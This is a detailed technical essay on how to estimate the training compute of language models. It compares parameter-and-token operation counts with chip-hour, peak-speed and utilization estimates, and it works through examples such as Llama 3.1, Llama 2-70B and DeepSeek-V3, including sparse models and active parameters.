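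6ND is a good approximation at the shorter length, but it leaves out between 40% and 57% of the work at the longer one. The effect on the total depends on how many tokens are processed at each length. If Meta had processed a twentieth of Llama's tokens at full length, attention in that stage would have added 3% to 7% to the 6ND total. Meta also masked attention between documents in the same sequence, which reduces the necessary work by an amount that depends on document length.

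In a standard transformer, attention adds to the estimate of six times parameters times tokens. The fraction it adds is the context length divided by six times the width, or by twelve times the width if the software skips masked pairs. Long contexts therefore add proportionally less compute in wide models than in narrow ones. Kaplan and colleagues left attention out because most of their runs used only 1,024 tokens of context. They considered its compute relatively small whenever the width is more than a twelfth of the context length. That threshold is too low, because at exactly a twelfth, attention takes as much compute as all the weights together, even when masked pairs are skipped.

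The effect is clear in small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 5 million to 902 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Attention added between 10% and 21% to the operation count, even when masked pairs were not counted. A model's shape also matters. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep transformers, includes a model with 75.5 million parameters in 63 layers, each 256 wide. Its detailed count of 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is about 1.8 times the 6ND estimate. For a deep model with 1.6 billion parameters, the detailed count is still 27% higher than 6ND.

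Rounded parameter counts can hide part of the gap between 6ND and a fuller count of operations. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) finds that the fuller count for Llama 2-7B at 4,096 tokens of context is 1.12 times 6ND, using the 7 billion parameters in the model's name. With the actual count of about 6.74 billion, the ratio is 1.16. Rounding can also lower the parameter count. *UberWeb* lists Tri-7B with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which would give 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, but lists its compute as 9.3 × 10²², which implies about 7.75 billion parameters. An estimate based on the name would be about 10% too low, a larger error than leaving out attention causes for Llama 3.1-405B at its shorter context length.

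### Embedding tables and the output layer

A model turns a token into numbers by looking up a row in its input embedding table. This requires no multiplication, so Epoch AI assigns the table zero FLOP. The output layer has the same number of parameters but uses all of them, because it calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Strictly speaking, the parameter count N should include the output layer and exclude the input table. If the two share one table, counting it once is correct.

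Llama 3.1-405B's input embedding table has 2.1 billion parameters, only 0.5% of the total. But in EleutherAI's Pythia-70M, the input and output embedding tables together contain about 51 million of the 70 million parameters, and only about 45 million parameters take part in multiplications for each token. The formula therefore overestimates operations by nearly 60% if it uses the total parameter count and underestimates them by nearly 60% if it uses the non-embedding count.

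Models that handle several kinds of data can have especially large embedding tables. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes models with a shared vocabulary of 117,000 tokens, whose total parameter count is up to five times the non-embedding count. Six FLOP per non-embedding parameter per token was a good estimate for the larger models but a poor one for the small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise concludes that compute estimates for small models with long contexts need both the attention and the vocabulary terms.

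### The Chinchilla and DeepSeek counts

Several groups have replaced 6ND with fuller counts, but these differ in what they include.

| Count | Input embedding | Output layer | Attention between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | No | No | No |
| 6ND with all parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Porian and colleagues, main count | No | Yes | No |
| Chinchilla paper | Yes | Yes | All pairs |
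| DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study | No | No | All pairs |
| Operations the training requires | No | Yes | Unmasked pairs |

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares DeepMind's term-by-term count with 6ND for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The ratio ranges from 0.99 to 1.10, and the paper concludes that the difference is too small to affect its analysis. But the published ratios don't match the published list of terms. For the smallest model, which has ten layers and a width of 640, the paper gives a ratio of 1.03, but adding up all the listed terms with a context of 2,048 tokens gives about 1.6. Leaving out the input embedding and the output layer reproduces all six ratios to within rounding, so the comparison probably omitted both. The 1.6 is also too high, because DeepMind's list counts looking up an embedding as a full matrix multiplication. Without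 that term the ratio is about 1.3, still well above 1.03.

DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study replaced 6N with a quantity called M, the FLOP per token outside the embeddings. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares the formulas and gives M as:

M = 72 × layers × width² + 12 × layers × width × context length

The first term of M is six times the non-embedding parameters, and the second is attention. At 4,096 tokens of context, the first term makes up 43% of M in a model 512 wide and 92% in a model 8,192 wide. DeepSeek reported that using M better predicted large models' performance from experiments on small ones, though M leaves out the output layer. Porian and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and DeepMind both count twice as much compute for attention as Kaplan does, and they suspect that both groups overlooked the mask.

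These details matter most for scaling laws, which researchers fit to small models and then apply to large ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.73, or 0.88 before an adjustment. DeepMind found a power of about 0.5, which means training much smaller models on more data. Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's approach on two datasets and got exponents of 0.86 and 0.84. Including the output layer in the count reduced both to about 0.70, and changes to the training settings accounted for the rest of the gap. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also trace much of the disagreement to the choice between total and non-embedding parameters. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), changing only how parameters were counted moved the exponent from 0.56 to 0.75.

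*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found that replacing a fuller count with 6ND made no visible difference to its fits, although leaving the embeddings out of N did change the results for one set of models. In a database, the approximation causes the smallest relative errors for the largest models, at least when they train mostly on short contexts. An error of 5% or 10% is small compared with the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" figure.

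### Repeated calculations

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often keep only some and recalculate the rest when needed, a technique called activation checkpointing. If a developer recalculates everything, the chips do the forward pass twice and execute about 8ND operations, a third more than 6ND.

Operation counting leaves out the calculations that checkpointing repeats, which makes sense because a developer with more memory could train the same model without them. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1-405B at 8,192 tokens of context without checkpointing. Porian and colleagues did use it. They report 3.03 × 10²¹ FLOP for all their experiments, and if they calculated that total with 6ND, their chips executed more. Chip-hours include the time spent on repeated calculations and on redoing work lost in a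 crash, so anyone comparing the two methods has to allow for both.

### Models that do not fit the formula

The formula assumes that each parameter takes part in one multiply-add per token in the forward pass, and that the developer trains all of them. For sparse models, N has to be the number of active parameters, those used for any one token. Other designs reuse parameters. A transformer that runs each token through one layer twelve times performs twelve times as many operations as the formula gives for that layer.

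Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. In an example from Epoch AI, a layer has 16 filters with 125 weights each, or 2,000 weights in all, and applies them at 200 × 200 positions. Each weight is therefore used in 40,000 multiply-adds per image. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so the forward pass takes 160 million FLOP per image. Counting two FLOP per weight, without accounting for this reuse, would give only 4,000.

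Epoch AI's answer for this layer is about 10¹² FLOP, which is 6,400 times too high because the calculation squares the height and width of the image instead of the width of the filter. The error makes the total for the whole example, 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 700 times too high. The formula is right in the table of layers on the same page but wrong in the table in Epoch AI's current documentation. Epoch AI's plausibility checks would probably catch an error this large in a new record, but they wouldn't cover separate estimates that other people make using the documentation.

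In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input text and the decoder processes the output text, so each token passes through only about half of the network. Google trained the 2017 Transformer to translate, with about 25,000 tokens of original text and 25,000 of translation in each batch. Multiplying the combined 50,000 tokens by the full parameter count would roughly double the compute estimate. Epoch AI avoids this by using 25,000 tokens for each of the 300,000 training steps, and its layer-by-layer count comes to 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

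That count makes the same mistake about the attention blocks' input size as Epoch AI's parameter count for this model, but here no second error offsets it. With the correct input size, the total is about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The simple formula, using Google's reported 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is closer to that total than the detailed count is. Epoch AI's table lists the model at 7.4 × 10¹⁸.

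Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen parameter needs no weight gradient. It still takes 4 FLOP per token if an earlier part of the network is being trained, because the error has to pass back through it, and only 2 otherwise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes adding speech to Llama 3 by training a speech encoder and an adapter that feed into the frozen language model. The language model's parameters would therefore take 4 FLOP per token in that stage, and 6ND would overstate their compute by half.

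For images and video, the estimator has to find out what counts as a token. A transformer that divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 squares processes 196 tokens per image, so using the number of images as D would make the estimate about 196 times too low. Some scientific models have no simple equivalent of the formula. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), which studies networks that predict the forces on atoms, replaces the 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass with a constant for each architecture, found by running models of different sizes and recording the operations.

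## Estimating from chip-hours, peak speed and utilization

If a report says which chips a developer used and for how long, an estimator can calculate training compute without knowing the model's size or how much data it processed:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training achieved.

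Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates images. OpenAI wrote that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 60,000 chip-hours. The V100, an Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 30%:

60,000 × 3,600 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the type of chip and the number of days. Epoch AI assumed the model was trained with 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a large company would have used them in 2020. The V100's peak speed with 32-bit numbers is 15.7 TFLOP/s, so the same calculation would give about 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth as much. Epoch AI also guessed the utilization. It would normally have assumed 30% to 40%, but chose the low end because the V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only if the model meets certain conditions, such as having matrix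 dimensions that are multiples of eight.

### What the chip-hours cover

Multiplying the number of chips by the elapsed time gives the wrong chip-hours if the number of chips varied. *EngGPT2*, a 2026 report on a language model, describes one stage that took about 20 hours on up to 512 A100 chips. Multiplying these gives 10,240 GPU-hours, but the report lists about 2,000 for the stage.

Developers also differ in which hours they count. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours for the logged training runs, while the whole project was allocated 9 million. The smaller number excludes post-training, evaluation, experiments and idle time. An estimate based only on the allocation would overstate the compute of the logged runs by a factor of about 4.5.

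A single table can count hours in two ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage of training, excluding discarded runs and retries. For one long-context stage, however, it counts all the time the developers had the cluster, including startup and recovery from failures, so the same utilization would not suit every row.

When a report gives neither chip-hours nor the numbers needed to calculate them, Epoch AI uses other public information or typical training runs to estimate them. For closed models, it may infer the size of a cluster from press reports.

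### Peak speed and number format

Chip makers list a separate peak speed for each number format, so the estimator needs to know the format as well as the chip. If the report doesn't state it, Epoch AI suggests inferring it from the year and the developer. In mid-2020 the software library PyTorch began using 16-bit numbers automatically on chips that supported them, and companies training large models also had a strong financial reason to use them.

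Datasheets often feature a speed that training can't normally reach. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half of the multiplications in a layer if half of its weights are zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia calls this sparsity, but it is unrelated to sparse models. According to Epoch AI, it matters only for running finished models. The sparse speed is twice the normal ("dense") speed, and sometimes only an asterisk marks the difference. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a recent example. Nvidia specifies 360,000 TFLOP/s for a system of 72 GB200 chips, or 5,000 per chip, but the dense speed is 2,500 per chip. Using the sparse speed would double the compute estimate.

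Nvidia lists the H100's dense peak speed as 989 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8. The sparse BF16 peak is also 1,979 TFLOP/s, so an estimator who sees that figure has to find out whether it is the dense FP8 or the sparse BF16 speed.

The peak speed must also be the one used to calculate utilization. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* describes training in a 4-bit format but reports utilization relative to the BF16 peak, which makes runs in different formats comparable. Multiplying that percentage by the chip's much higher 4-bit peak would greatly overstate the compute.

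Some papers don't name the chip. The estimator can then guess from the developer (Google usually trains on its own chips, called TPUs) or use an average for the year. Epoch AI's older guide has a table of these averages, but its 16-bit value for 2019 and 2020 is 420 TFLOP/s. That is 3.4 times the V100's peak, so using it for a model trained on V100s would overstate the compute by the same factor. The average probably treats boards as single chips, since Google advertised 420 TFLOP/s for a board of four TPU v3 chips.

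Even the correct peak speed can differ from the speed a chip reaches in practice. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with consumer hardware, reports that a single large matrix multiplication reached about 270 TFLOP/s on an Nvidia L40S with an advertised peak of 362 TFLOP/s. On an RTX 5060 Ti, a similar test reached 108% of the supposed peak. A utilization of 40% is therefore closer to the achievable limit on some chips than on others, so a percentage from one chip may not be a good estimate for another.

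### Two measures of utilization

As a formula, model FLOP utilization (MFU) is:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP required per token ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that developers calculate MFU from the model's architecture and the measured throughput rather than reading it from a counter on the chip. They usually take the FLOP required per token to be six times the parameter count, though some calculations, such as the one in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), add attention. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B on a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the simple formula gives, which would make the MFU of the same run 9% higher.

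Under this definition, if a developer publishes both its MFU and the matching chip-hours, multiplying them by the peak speed cancels the speed and time terms and leaves tokens multiplied by FLOP per token. This is the developer's own operation count. It is still useful when the developer hasn't disclosed the number of parameters or tokens, but it can't independently verify those figures.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated calculations. Full activation checkpointing repeats the whole forward pass, which makes HFU a third higher than model FLOP utilization (MFU). A compute estimate that mistakenly uses HFU instead of MFU is then also a third too high.

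*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) tested a model of GPT-3's size on 64 A100s. With full checkpointing, each training step took 18.13 seconds. The paper's method repeated far fewer calculations and took 13.75 seconds, with an MFU of 51.4% and an HFU of 52.8%. The two times imply an MFU of about 39% with full checkpointing, which corresponds to an HFU of about 52%. The chips were about equally busy in both cases, but with full checkpointing a quarter of their work was repeated calculations.

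Epoch AI has separate columns for MFU and HFU and prefers MFU, but developers don't always label them correctly. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job with full checkpointing whose reported MFU was 26%. Counting the repeated forward pass raised the figure to 33%, close to the 34% indicated by the chips' own counters. The paper calls the 33% an MFU, although it is an HFU by the usual definition. Using it as the MFU would make a compute estimate 27% too high.

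### Llama 2-70B, estimated both ways

Epoch AI's note on Llama 2-70B takes Meta's 1,720,320 GPU-hours, an A100 peak of 311.84 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 40%:

1,720,320 × 3,600 × (311.84 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Six times 70 billion parameters times 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI recorded 8.1 × 10²³, the rounded average of the two estimates.

The two results differ by only 9%, but this depends on the assumed utilization of 40%. A utilization of 30% would have given 5.8 × 10²³, and 50% would have given 9.7 × 10²³. The comparison shows that Meta's published figures for parameters, tokens and GPU-hours are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

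The record's MFU of 0.4191975017 adds nothing to this, since it comes from the compute figure itself. Over the GPU-hours Meta reported, chips running at the A100's rounded peak of 312 TFLOP/s would have executed:

1,720,320 × 3,600 × (312 × 10¹²) = 1.93226 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the recorded 8.1 × 10²³ by this peak output reproduces the MFU to all ten decimal places, so multiplying the peak output by the MFU of 0.419 will always return 8.1 × 10²³, even if that figure is wrong. Operation counting alone gives an MFU of 43.5%. Anyone using the MFU column to study how efficiently developers train should first remove values like this one.

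### The gap in Llama 3.1-405B's hours

Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1-405B, depending on the number of chips and the context length, but the figure calculated from its published GPU-hours is lower. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, which reproduces Meta's summary of the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have executed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Meta's stated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 35% of that.

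Downtime explains much of the difference. MFU measures utilization only while training is running, whereas the GPU-hours may also include time lost to crashes and restarts. During one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Meta reported an MFU of 41% on 16,384 chips, and multiplying that by 90% gives about 37%.

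Attention may account for the rest of the gap. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP probably excludes the compute used for attention, but its reported MFU may include it. Counting attention would raise the implied utilization to between 36% and 37%. The GPU-hours could also cover stages other than pretraining, since Meta describes them as the total GPU time required for training each model and doesn't say how much went to fine-tuning.

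An estimator who knew only the chip-hours and the 41% utilization would get 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18% above Meta's number. That is a good result for this method. The method works much less well for the two smaller models in the family, which Meta trained on at least 15 trillion tokens each.

| Model | H100-hours | Compute from parameters and tokens | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 14% |
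| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35% |

Attention accounts for a larger share of the computation in narrower models, but counting it at 8,192 tokens of context would still put the 8B model's utilization below 19%. Assuming 40% would therefore more than double the compute estimate.

The 70B model's entry shows how such an assumption can affect the database. At 40% utilization, the model's GPU-hours give 9.97 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The geometric mean of that and the operation count is 7.93 × 10²⁴, exactly the figure in Epoch AI's 2025 table, so Epoch AI almost certainly averaged the two. The assumed utilization raised the entry 26% above the operation count, and the increase carried over to the entry for AI Singapore's SEA-LION v3, which builds on this model.

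### Does 30% to 50% still hold?

Epoch AI describes utilization of 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed training runs. An older Epoch AI guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The evidence it cites is mixed, with measurements from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and one researcher's guess that a team that doesn't try hard to optimize would get 10%.

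MFU varies even more widely in reports from 2025 and 2026. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports the highest, 56% on 128 H100s. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models trained on the same four H100s. MFU was 12.4% for the smallest model, which has 160 million parameters, and about 51% for the models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion. Each training step of the smallest model involves so little arithmetic that fixed overhead, such as starting programs on the chip and moving data, takes up much of the time.

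MFU can often be calculated for reports that don't state it. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a throughput of 7,700 tokens per second per H100 for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is an MFU of 33%. The first *Apertus* (2025) report gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours for its 70-billion-parameter model. On chips with the same peak speed as the H100, that is an MFU of 32%.

Other recent runs fall well below the range. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which covers further training of two small models on Turkish legal text, reports a median MFU of 19% to 21% on up to 400 H100s. *EngGPT2* reports 21% for pre-training and as little as 8% for a later stage. In the largest of the recent runs with detailed figures, the AI developer Reflection pre-trained Beam, a sparse model, on 6,144 B300-generation Nvidia chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% when the run was going smoothly.

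| Training run | Chips | MFU while training |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | 56% |
| *Neurograf v1*, 1.5B and 3.2B | 4 H100 | about 51% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | H100 | 33% (calculated) |
| *Apertus*, 70B | GH200 | 32% (calculated) |
| *EngGPT2*, pre-training | A100 | 21% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 B300 | 21% |
| *Mecellem Models*, 1.7B and 4B | up to 400 H100 | 19–21% |
| *Neurograf v1*, 160M | 4 H100 | 12% |

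These runs aren't a representative sample, and the companies with the largest clusters rarely publish such figures. Still, only two of the eight rows fall between 30% and 50%. That range seems reasonable for a dense model of several billion parameters or more, trained by an experienced team on chips it knows well. It looks too high for very small models, and Beam suggests it may also be too high for sparse models on the newest chips. Epoch AI once found that utilization was rising by a factor of 1.1 a year, but it had figures for only 22 models, and the uncertainty range included no growth. The recent reports give little reason to assume utilization has kept rising.

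Beam also shows how much further utilization falls when the hours cover all the elapsed time. After a restart, training took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal MFU, which lowered the average MFU over all training steps from 21% to 18%. The run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and Reflection used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time, so utilization over the whole period was about 14% (18% × 77%).

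The published totals confirm this. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed, the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days, so the implied utilization is 13%. Someone who knew only the number of chips and days and assumed 40% utilization would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 3.1, just outside the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" record.

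Similarly, the 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus exclude failures and downtime. Its developers estimate that with these included, a run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Utilization would then be 21%, compared with 32% for the hours they counted. Estimators therefore need to know whether the hours include interruptions before they choose a utilization figure.

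Low MFU figures for long-context stages can understate how much arithmetic the chips did. Beam's MFU fell to 7.7% when Reflection trained it on contexts of 512,000 tokens, but Reflection's count of required operations leaves out attention. Attention made up only about 2% of the work in pre-training and probably a much larger share at that length, so the omission may explain some of the drop.

### A cross-check across 106 models

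In *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024), Morand, Ligozat and Névéol compared chip-hours and compute across Epoch AI's whole database of notable models. They needed GPU-hours for as many models as possible to estimate the environmental impact of training. For some models, they could multiply the number of chips by the training time. For others, they divided Epoch AI's compute figure by the chip's peak speed, which gives the GPU-hours training would have taken at 100% utilization.

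Morand and colleagues could apply both methods to 106 models. They excluded those with obvious anomalies and fitted a line to the remaining 87 on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.00, so the ratio between the two results was about the same for small and large models. The actual hours were about 3.7 times the hours at peak speed, which corresponds to a utilization of about 27%.

That is below the 30% to 50% range, but there are reasons not to treat it as a measurement of MFU. For each chip, the study used the highest peak speed among several number formats, which makes utilization look too low for any model trained in a slower format. The comparison is also partly circular, because where Epoch AI had calculated a model's compute from its chip-hours and an assumed utilization, dividing by the peak speed recovers the assumption. The fit explains 98% of the variation, but mostly because the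 models vary enormously in size, and individual models can still be far from the line.

The anomalies may be more useful to people who work with the database, because they reveal errors that can't be seen in the compute column alone. Many were fine-tuned models, for which Epoch AI's compute figure included the base model but the training time didn't. In other cases, Morand and colleagues found that the compute figure was based on the wrong peak speed.

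### Choosing between the two methods

Epoch AI's preference for operation counting makes sense for a large dense model with short contexts. The error in 6ND is then usually no more than about 10%, whereas utilization differs by a factor of more than four among the runs in the table above. Epoch AI compared the methods on a few models, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. A difference of that size is acceptable for plotting long-term trends but too large for ranking models of similar size.

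Averaging the two estimates, as Epoch AI did for both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, is harder to justify. An average helps when both are about equally reliable. If one is off by 10% and the other could be off by a factor of two, giving them equal weight mostly adds error.

Chip-hours are the better evidence in some situations:

- **The developer has disclosed the hardware but not the data.** Without a token count, operation counting needs a guess that can easily be worse than a guess about utilization.
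- **The architecture is unusual or poorly described.** A measured speed is then more reliable than a formula designed for a standard transformer. *EngGPT2* calculates its own total this way, multiplying 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training by an average speed of 65.52 TFLOP/s to get 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.
- **The training includes a lot of reinforcement learning.** As with AlphaGo Zero, a count of parameter updates can miss most of the work. Utilization is especially uncertain in this case, though, because generating text uses chips differently from training on it.
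- **The question is about energy, cost or demand for chips.** Repeated calculations and downtime consume real resources, so leaving them out would defeat the purpose.

Chip-hours also allow a check that requires no guess about utilization. A training run can't execute more operations than its chips could at peak speed, so if the operation count exceeds that limit, either an input is wrong or the two figures cover different work. In practice, an implied MFU above about 60% already deserves a second look. The check also works for sparse models whose developers publish chip-hours, as DeepSeek did for V3, and can reveal that someone counted all the parameters instead of only the active ones.

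## Sparse models and active parameters

For a sparse language model, the N in 6ND is the number of active parameters, because the model uses only those parameters to process a given token.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In each layer of a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small set of weights that computes a score for each expert. The token passes through the experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. In the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each layer has 128 experts and each token goes to four of them.

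An expert that the router does not select for a token does no multiply-adds for that token. It produces no output, so the backward pass has no gradients to calculate for it, and its weights add none of the usual six FLOP. Different tokens may go to different experts, but each token uses the same number of experts, and all experts are the same size. Total training compute is therefore six times active parameters times tokens, even if the router selects some experts more often than others. Epoch AI follows this rule and counts only the connections in active experts.

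DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers. The first three layers are dense, and each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token uses the shared expert and eight of the routed ones. The layer sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) are enough to calculate the active parameter count.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Calculation | Active parameters |
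|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 61 × 187.1 million | 11.4 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks in the dense layers | 3 × 396.4 million | 1.2 billion |
| Experts | 58 × 9 × 44.0 million | 23.0 billion |
| Routers | 58 × 1.8 million | 0.1 billion |
| Output layer | 129,280 × 7,168 | 0.9 billion |
| Total | | 36.6 billion |

DeepSeek rounds this to 37 billion. The experts hold about 656 billion parameters, 98% of the model, and a token uses 3.5% of them.

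### DeepSeek-V3 worked in full

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With all 671 billion parameters it would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much and more than the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips. Dividing the active-parameter estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by those chip-hours gives about 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The larger estimate, based on total parameters, is incompatible with the reported hours because it would require about 6,200 TFLOP/s per chip, three times the 8-bit peak.

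DeepSeek's own utilization figure is higher because it counts the computation used for attention. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report 385 TFLOP/s per chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. They count 250 billion FLOP per token at 4,096 tokens of context, while six times 37 billion parameters is 222 billion. On their count, pretraining took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13% more than the simple formula gives. They also report a utilization of 43.7% of the same peak, which includes the masked half of the attention work.

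DeepSeek probably calculated its reported chip-hours by multiplying a measured rate of chip-hours per trillion tokens by the number of tokens, so the hours are less independent of the token count than they look. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.667 million chip-hours, within about 0.1% of the reported number, which leaves almost no time for crashes or restarts. The reported number is also exactly 180,000 hours per trillion tokens. If DeepSeek did calculate the hours this way, the cluster's records would show somewhat more.

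*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict slightly lower figures of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It seems to have assumed a theoretically optimal 13.4 trillion tokens rather than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used, which would explain most of the gap.

### Choosing a peak speed for mixed formats

DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers but kept some parts of the model, including the attention comparisons and the output layer, at higher precision. The 343 TFLOP/s from the simple formula is a utilization of only 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Because the run mixed precisions, neither the 8-bit peak nor the higher-precision peak applies to all of it.

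With a breakdown of the work, an estimator could calculate a blended peak. The two speeds Zhao and colleagues report imply that the attention comparisons take about 30 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token. The output layer takes nearly 6 billion. If both ran at the 16-bit peak and everything else ran at the 8-bit peak, the chip's limit would be about 1,730 TFLOP/s and its utilization would be 22%.

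Reports rarely give enough detail for this calculation. The usual utilization range of 30% to 50% comes largely from 16-bit training, so it should be applied to the 16-bit peak. At 40% utilization, V3's pretraining hours give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak, which is 15% above the formula's estimate, and 7.6 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit peak, which is more than double the formula's estimate.

A mistake of this kind may explain Epoch AI's earlier figure for V3, 4.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To three digits, it equals the 2.788 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported for all stages of training, times 1,513 TFLOP/s, times a utilization of 30%. The speed used here is the 8-bit peak of the PCIe version of the chip, but DeepSeek used the faster SXM version.

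### What developers count as active

Developers don't all count the same parameters as active. For estimating compute, the count should include the output layer and exclude the input embedding table, as with dense models. OpenAI follows this rule for gpt-oss. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, exclude both. Their definition would give gpt-oss-20b about 3.0 billion active parameters instead of the 3.6 billion OpenAI reports, which would lower a compute estimate by 16%.

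DeepSeek has published two active-parameter counts for V3. One is 36.6 billion, including the output layer, and the other is 36.7 billion, including both the output layer and the input embeddings. The layer-by-layer count supports the first, because adding the input embeddings would raise the total to about 37.6 billion. DeepSeek evidently had trouble with this calculation too, since the file's history contains a change titled "fix the calculation of act params".

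V3's shared expert has about 2.6 billion parameters across all layers, or 7% of the active count, while the routers make up 0.3%. An estimator who only scaled the routed experts by 8/256 would miss the shared expert.

V3 also has a multi-token prediction module, an extra layer that learns to predict one token further ahead. DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion active parameters excludes this module, which DeepSeek says has 1.5 billion, including 0.9 billion for a second use of the output layer. Training it on every token would add about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4%. The finished model can run without the module, but training it still used compute. Adding it brings the estimate to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's current figure and may be how Epoch AI arrived at it.

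The module also changes the total parameter count. DeepSeek explains that the model's size on Hugging Face is 685 billion parameters, with 671 billion for the main model and 14 billion for the module. This doesn't affect an estimate based on active parameters, but readers can mistake the 671 and 685 billion totals for two different models.

A model's name can also be misleading about its parameter count. A model called "8x1B" has eight experts per layer and is based on a 1-billion-parameter dense design, but the experts share the attention blocks, so the total is less than eight times the dense model's. With the proportions that Liew and colleagues use, it has about 6.25 billion parameters outside the embeddings and output layer, of which 1.75 billion are active if each token goes to two experts.

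### Recorded figures that the formula reproduces

For many sparse models, the developer's active parameter and token counts reproduce the figure that Epoch AI lists.

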